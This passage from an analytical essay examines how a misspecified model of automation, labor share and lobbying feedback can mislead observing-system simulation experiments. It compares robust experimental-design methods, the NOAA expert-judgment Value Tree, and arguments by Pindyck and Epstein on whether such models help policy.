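Lobbying data don't fix this. With a true *α* of 0.2, the influence index reaches 2.2 in year five. Fitting both readings gives *α* = 0.21, which is nearly right, and *β* = 0.47, which should be zero. The model fits both numbers exactly, so the analyst has no reason to suspect it, and a government might pass a labor law to weaken a link that doesn't exist. Yearly labor-share data wouldn't help much either, because the false path and the true one differ by at most about 0.2 points in the first five years, well within an error of 0.5.

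The only indicator that could correct this mistake is a measure of the push itself, perhaps from a survey of the tasks that employers have automated. An analyst who knew the push had grown would expect a fall of 6.0 points without any loop, and so would find no evidence of one. But the ranking puts this indicator last, with a score of exactly zero, because the original model treats the push as already known.

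An identical-twin OSSE would never reveal the problem, because its nature run would also have a constant push. The assimilating model would then recover the loop gain correctly on average, and every check would pass.

The scores change if the analyst allows for the push growing or shrinking. Suppose it changes by the same unknown amount each year, with a prior of 0 ± 0.1 points. Growth of 0.01 points a year adds 0.1 points to the five-year fall, and so does a loop gain of 0.01, so the analyst can't distinguish them from a single labor-share reading. The table gives the uncertainty in ln *αβ*, using the same linear calculation as the worked case. The measure of the push in the last row is accurate to 0.02 points a year.

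| Readings in year five | Push assumed constant | Growth of push unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Labor share | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Lobbying | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Labor share and a measure of the push | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Labor share and lobbying were nearly tied, and now lobbying is clearly better. Measuring the push restores almost all of labor share's lost value.

### More data can make a wrong answer more certain

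*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) shows that the problem is general, using an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. Without friction, the machine would produce 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction wastes a growing share as effort rises. Someone who ignores friction fits a straight line to the measurements. With 11 measurements, the estimated efficiency is 0.562 ± 0.029. With 91, it is 0.571 ± 0.012. The extra measurements barely change the estimate but shrink its standard error, so the true value of 0.65 is more than six standard errors away instead of three.

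A discrepancy term is a flexible curve that stands for whatever the model leaves out. In *Learning about Physical Parameters* (Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, 2014), adding one recovered the machine's true efficiency of 0.65, but only with realistic prior information about the discrepancy. It was enough to know that the losses are zero at zero effort and grow from there. When O'Hagan added the term without such information, the range of plausible efficiencies became much wider but still missed 0.65. More data didn't narrow the range, because for any efficiency, some discrepancy curve makes the model fit perfectly.

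Allowing for unspecified errors in a model of society does little good. The analyst needs to know something about how the model is wrong, for example that automation is more likely to speed up than to slow down.

An estimate that changes with the range of data used can be a sign that the model is wrong. For O'Hagan's machine, the straight line fitted to unlimited data gives an efficiency of 0.605 for efforts up to 2 and 0.529 for efforts between 2 and 6, whereas a correct model would give the same efficiency in both ranges. In the society without a loop, the inferred gain falls from 0.099 in year five to 0.073 in year six and 0.058 in year seven. The analyst could see that decline if the error in labor share were 0.1 points, but not if it were 0.5.

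### Ranking in several different societies

The most direct remedy is to run the OSSE on nature runs with different structures and keep the indicators that help in all of them. The society with the accelerating push would be a good one to include, because a labor-share reading there leaves the analyst with a worse estimate than no data would. With the worked case's prior, the analyst's best guess for the loop gain starts at 0.06. The labor-share reading raises it to about 0.08, further from the true value of zero, and makes the analyst more confident in it. A lobbying reading leaves the guess close to 0.06. Labor share would fail this test alone but pass if combined with a measure of the push.

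Zeng and colleagues suggest a similar precaution for instrument errors, running OSSEs for both the best and worst cases. They admit the worst case is hard to define because it depends on "unknown unknowns".

Using several nature runs also tests only for the mistakes that somebody thought of. If the same few people build five models and all five have a constant push, the five rankings will agree and all be wrong. For the same reason, nobody should turn agreement into a probability. If labor share ranks above lobbying in 18 of 20 pairings of nature run and assimilating model, labor share isn't necessarily 90% likely to be better in the real world, because the 20 pairings aren't a random sample of possible societies.

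### Designs that allow for a wrong model

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose data when the model may be wrong. It treats the choice as a game in which the experimenter picks a design, and an imaginary opponent then picks the least helpful version of reality within a set distance of the experimenter's model. The experimenter's best response is to count each observation as a fraction of one. This fraction, between 0 and 1, is higher the more the experimenter trusts the model, and at 1 the method becomes ordinary Bayesian design.

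One of their tests simulated an experiment in which 100 people each see one of two versions of something, such as a web page, to estimate each version's success rate. The model treats the rates as fixed, but in the simulated truth they vary at random around their long-run values, so the results are noisier than the model assumes. Over 10,000 simulated experiments, the typical error was 0.106 for the standard design and 0.071 for the robust design at its best setting.

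Part of that improvement came from discounting the observations, not from choosing better data. When Abdulsamad and colleagues picked designs at random, discounting alone cut the error from 0.109 to about 0.090. The best robust design was also odd, because it showed all 100 people the same version and relied on the prior for the other version. Setting trust in the model too low raised the typical error to 0.120, which was worse than with the standard method. In a second problem, fitting a straight line to data with occasional extreme values, the robust design reduced the error only from 0.257 to 0.247.

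*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) presents a method that gives less weight to readings that look contaminated. In one example, the goal was to find two hidden objects by measuring signal strength at chosen points. When some of the readings were corrupt, the robust method located both objects and the standard method did not. In another example, about how a drug's concentration changes over time, the robust method did worse than the standard one when the model was right. Applied to society, the robust method would discount a sudden jump in an indicator whether the jump was an error in the data or the first sign of a runaway loop.

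Neither approach would have kept the analyst from reporting the false loop. Counting the labor-share reading as a quarter of an observation doubles the error but doesn't change the estimate, giving 0.099 ± 0.098. In a linear model with only one unknown, applying the same discount to every indicator also leaves their ranking unchanged.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split a model's prediction error into three parts: the error of the best version of the model, the error from having limited data, and an interaction that can make the total larger or smaller. Better data can reduce the last two but not the first. They also point out that a wrong model does damage twice, because researchers use it both to choose the data and to interpret them.

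*Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) reviews several methods for coping with a wrong model. The paper calls one group "at best a partial solution" because it depends on the modeler being able to build a better model. Methods that guard against a worst case need someone to decide how large an error to guard against, and the paper notes that nobody yet knows how to decide this. Anyone using these methods with a model of society would have to guess the size of the error.

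### Testing the ranking on the past

Weather researchers check an OSSE by withholding real data, and social scientists could do the same. They would choose a past change, such as the spread of industrial robots, fit the model to the data up to a certain year, and forecast the next ten years of labor share. Then they would withhold one indicator at a time and measure how much worse the forecasts became. Repeating the test on a simulated version of the period and comparing the results would show whether the OSSE exaggerates an indicator's value.

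This observing system experiment (OSE) has to use forecasts as its score because nobody knows the true loop gain of any past society, so researchers can't check directly which data would have revealed it. They also have few past episodes to test. Someone who picks the best of three indicators at random will be right a third of the time, so one success is weak evidence. Three successes in a row would happen by chance only once in 27 attempts, but three independent episodes with comparable data would be hard to find. For surveys of AI use, there are no past episodes.

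A simpler check is to publish the model's forecasts now and compare them with what happens. In the society without a loop, the analyst's year-five estimate implies that labor share will fall 10.7 points by year seven. It actually falls 9.1 points, a gap of 1.6. If labor-share readings have an error of 0.5, the forecast is uncertain by about 1.9 points, so the gap would be no reason to doubt the model. If the error is 0.1, the forecast is uncertain by only about 0.4 points, and the gap would raise serious doubts. Even then, it wouldn't show what was wrong with the model, and an analyst attached to the loop could keep it in the model by lowering the gain to 0.058.

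### Couplings that drift

The strength of a feedback may change. A new campaign-finance law or a voter backlash could halve the influence that a given amount of money buys. Modelers usually allow for this by letting each coupling strength drift at random, so its uncertainty grows a little every year unless new data reduce it.

Suppose the logarithm of *α* typically drifts by 0.2 a year. An estimate that was exact ten years ago would now be uncertain by 0.2 × √10 = 0.63, which is more than the 0.5 that the worked case assumed before any data were collected. Suppose also that each year's lobbying reading can determine ln *α* to within 0.24. If *α* were constant, ten readings would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.08. With the drift, the uncertainty never falls below about 0.18, however many years of readings there are. Drift therefore makes old data less useful, and it makes indicators that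 are reported often and with little delay more useful relative to those with a long history.

Letting couplings drift also makes a wrong model harder to detect. The fall in the gain from 0.099 to 0.073 to 0.058 was a sign that the analyst's model was wrong. If the model allows drift, the analyst will read the same numbers as a real loop growing weaker.

### Would it be better to ask experts?

It is reasonable to ask whether an agency should use a simulation at all. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, the economist Pindyck (2015) calls models that combine climate and the economy "close to useless" for policy analysis and argues that they give an illusion of knowledge and precision. Models of this kind produced the trillion-dollar values for better climate satellites. Pindyck is not persuaded by modelers who say they can deal with ignorance by attaching probability distributions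 to the parameters, and would rather use plausible estimates from experts, which make no claim to scientific authority. His criticism applies directly to an OSSE of society, which would attach a distribution to every coupling strength. *Climate Models as Economic Guides* adds that more complex models may only reveal that earlier estimates of uncertainty were too small.

NOAA already has an alternative based on expert judgment, called the Value Tree. According to NOAA (2016), its staff interviewed about 500 experts on about 1,100 products, such as forecasts and warnings. The experts scored how well each product currently performs, and then how well it would perform without one data source but with all the others. Staff combined the scores through a hierarchy of 26 service areas and four goals. Most of the experts use the data and have no stake in a particular instrument, and they can consider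 things that no forecasting model includes. The method is still in use, and *Value-Tree Development and Weighting Through User Input and Evaluation* describes a 2023 update of a version that covers the whole federal government.

NOAA reports that, for some products, the losses experts predicted from removing single sources added up to as much as 2,000% of the product's score. The total can reasonably exceed 100%, because if two sources are both essential, losing either one reduces the score to zero. But a total of 2,000% would require at least 20 sources, even if each were essential. NOAA judged the highest totals implausible and generally reduced them to 150%.

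The results also depend on how staff drew the tree. The four goals have equal weight, but the weather goal has 11 service areas and the others have four or five each, so each weather area carries about 2.3% of the total weight and each area under the other goals carries 5–6%. The method also tends to favor existing systems over new ones, which is a serious drawback for anyone deciding what to start collecting.

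NOAA had not calibrated the experts' answers against experiments. Its staff validated the output by looking for rankings that seemed inappropriate and adjusting the tree until the agency's leaders found the results reasonable. A ranking that has passed this test is unlikely to include anything the leaders would strongly disagree with.

In *Why Model?*, the best-known defense of simulation, Epstein (2008) argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already using a model, but one whose assumptions are hidden and whose consistency nobody has tested. Writing the model down lets other people change an assumption and see what happens. Epstein also argues that theory often has to come before data. For example, physicists looked for radio waves only after Maxwell's equations had implied that they existed.

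Epstein is right about the false loop, because anyone reading the two equations can ask why the push is constant and work out in a few minutes what follows if it isn't. An expert who says that lobbying data "feel more important" may be relying on the same assumption without anyone knowing. But Pindyck's criticism is right once a briefing leaves out the equations and reports only a number like 0.099 ± 0.010, because its readers can't see the assumption either.

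Expert judgment would also be weaker here than it is at NOAA. Forecasters have used balloon and satellite data for decades and have seen what happens when some of it is missing, but nobody has that kind of experience with surveys of reliance on AI. Experts may be most useful for criticizing the model, for example by pointing out that automation is speeding up. Zeng and colleagues recommend that NOAA use the Value Tree and OSSEs together, and there is more reason to combine them when both are this uncertain.

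### Which results survive a wrong model

Some results depend much less on the model than others. In the worked case, labor-share data could be used to estimate the loop gain *αβ*, but not *α* and *β* separately. This is still true when the push accelerates, because labor share then falls by 6 + 10.5*αβ* + (*αβ*)² points in five years, which depends only on the product. The result would fail only if influence also affected something else that people measure.

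Findings about which indicators are redundant also hold up fairly well when the model is wrong. Two labor-share series that both react to a burst of inflation will provide overlapping information whatever the model's coupling strengths are, and researchers can use past data to estimate how closely the two series' errors move together, without any model of AI and politics.

If an OSSE shows that certain data can't separate two explanations, the finding will usually hold in the real world, which tends to offer more explanations than the model does. A finding that an indicator adds nothing needs more care, because the model's builder may have assumed that result, as with the push.

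The exact order of the indicators is sensitive to the model's assumptions. Labor share and lobbying were nearly tied, at 0.54 and 0.53, but changing one assumption put lobbying clearly ahead, at 0.66 to 0.54. The percentage reductions in uncertainty are even more sensitive. A labor-share reading reduces the uncertainty about the logarithm of the loop gain by 24% if the push is constant but by only 6% if it is unknown, so the 24% mostly reflects the analyst's assumption about the push.
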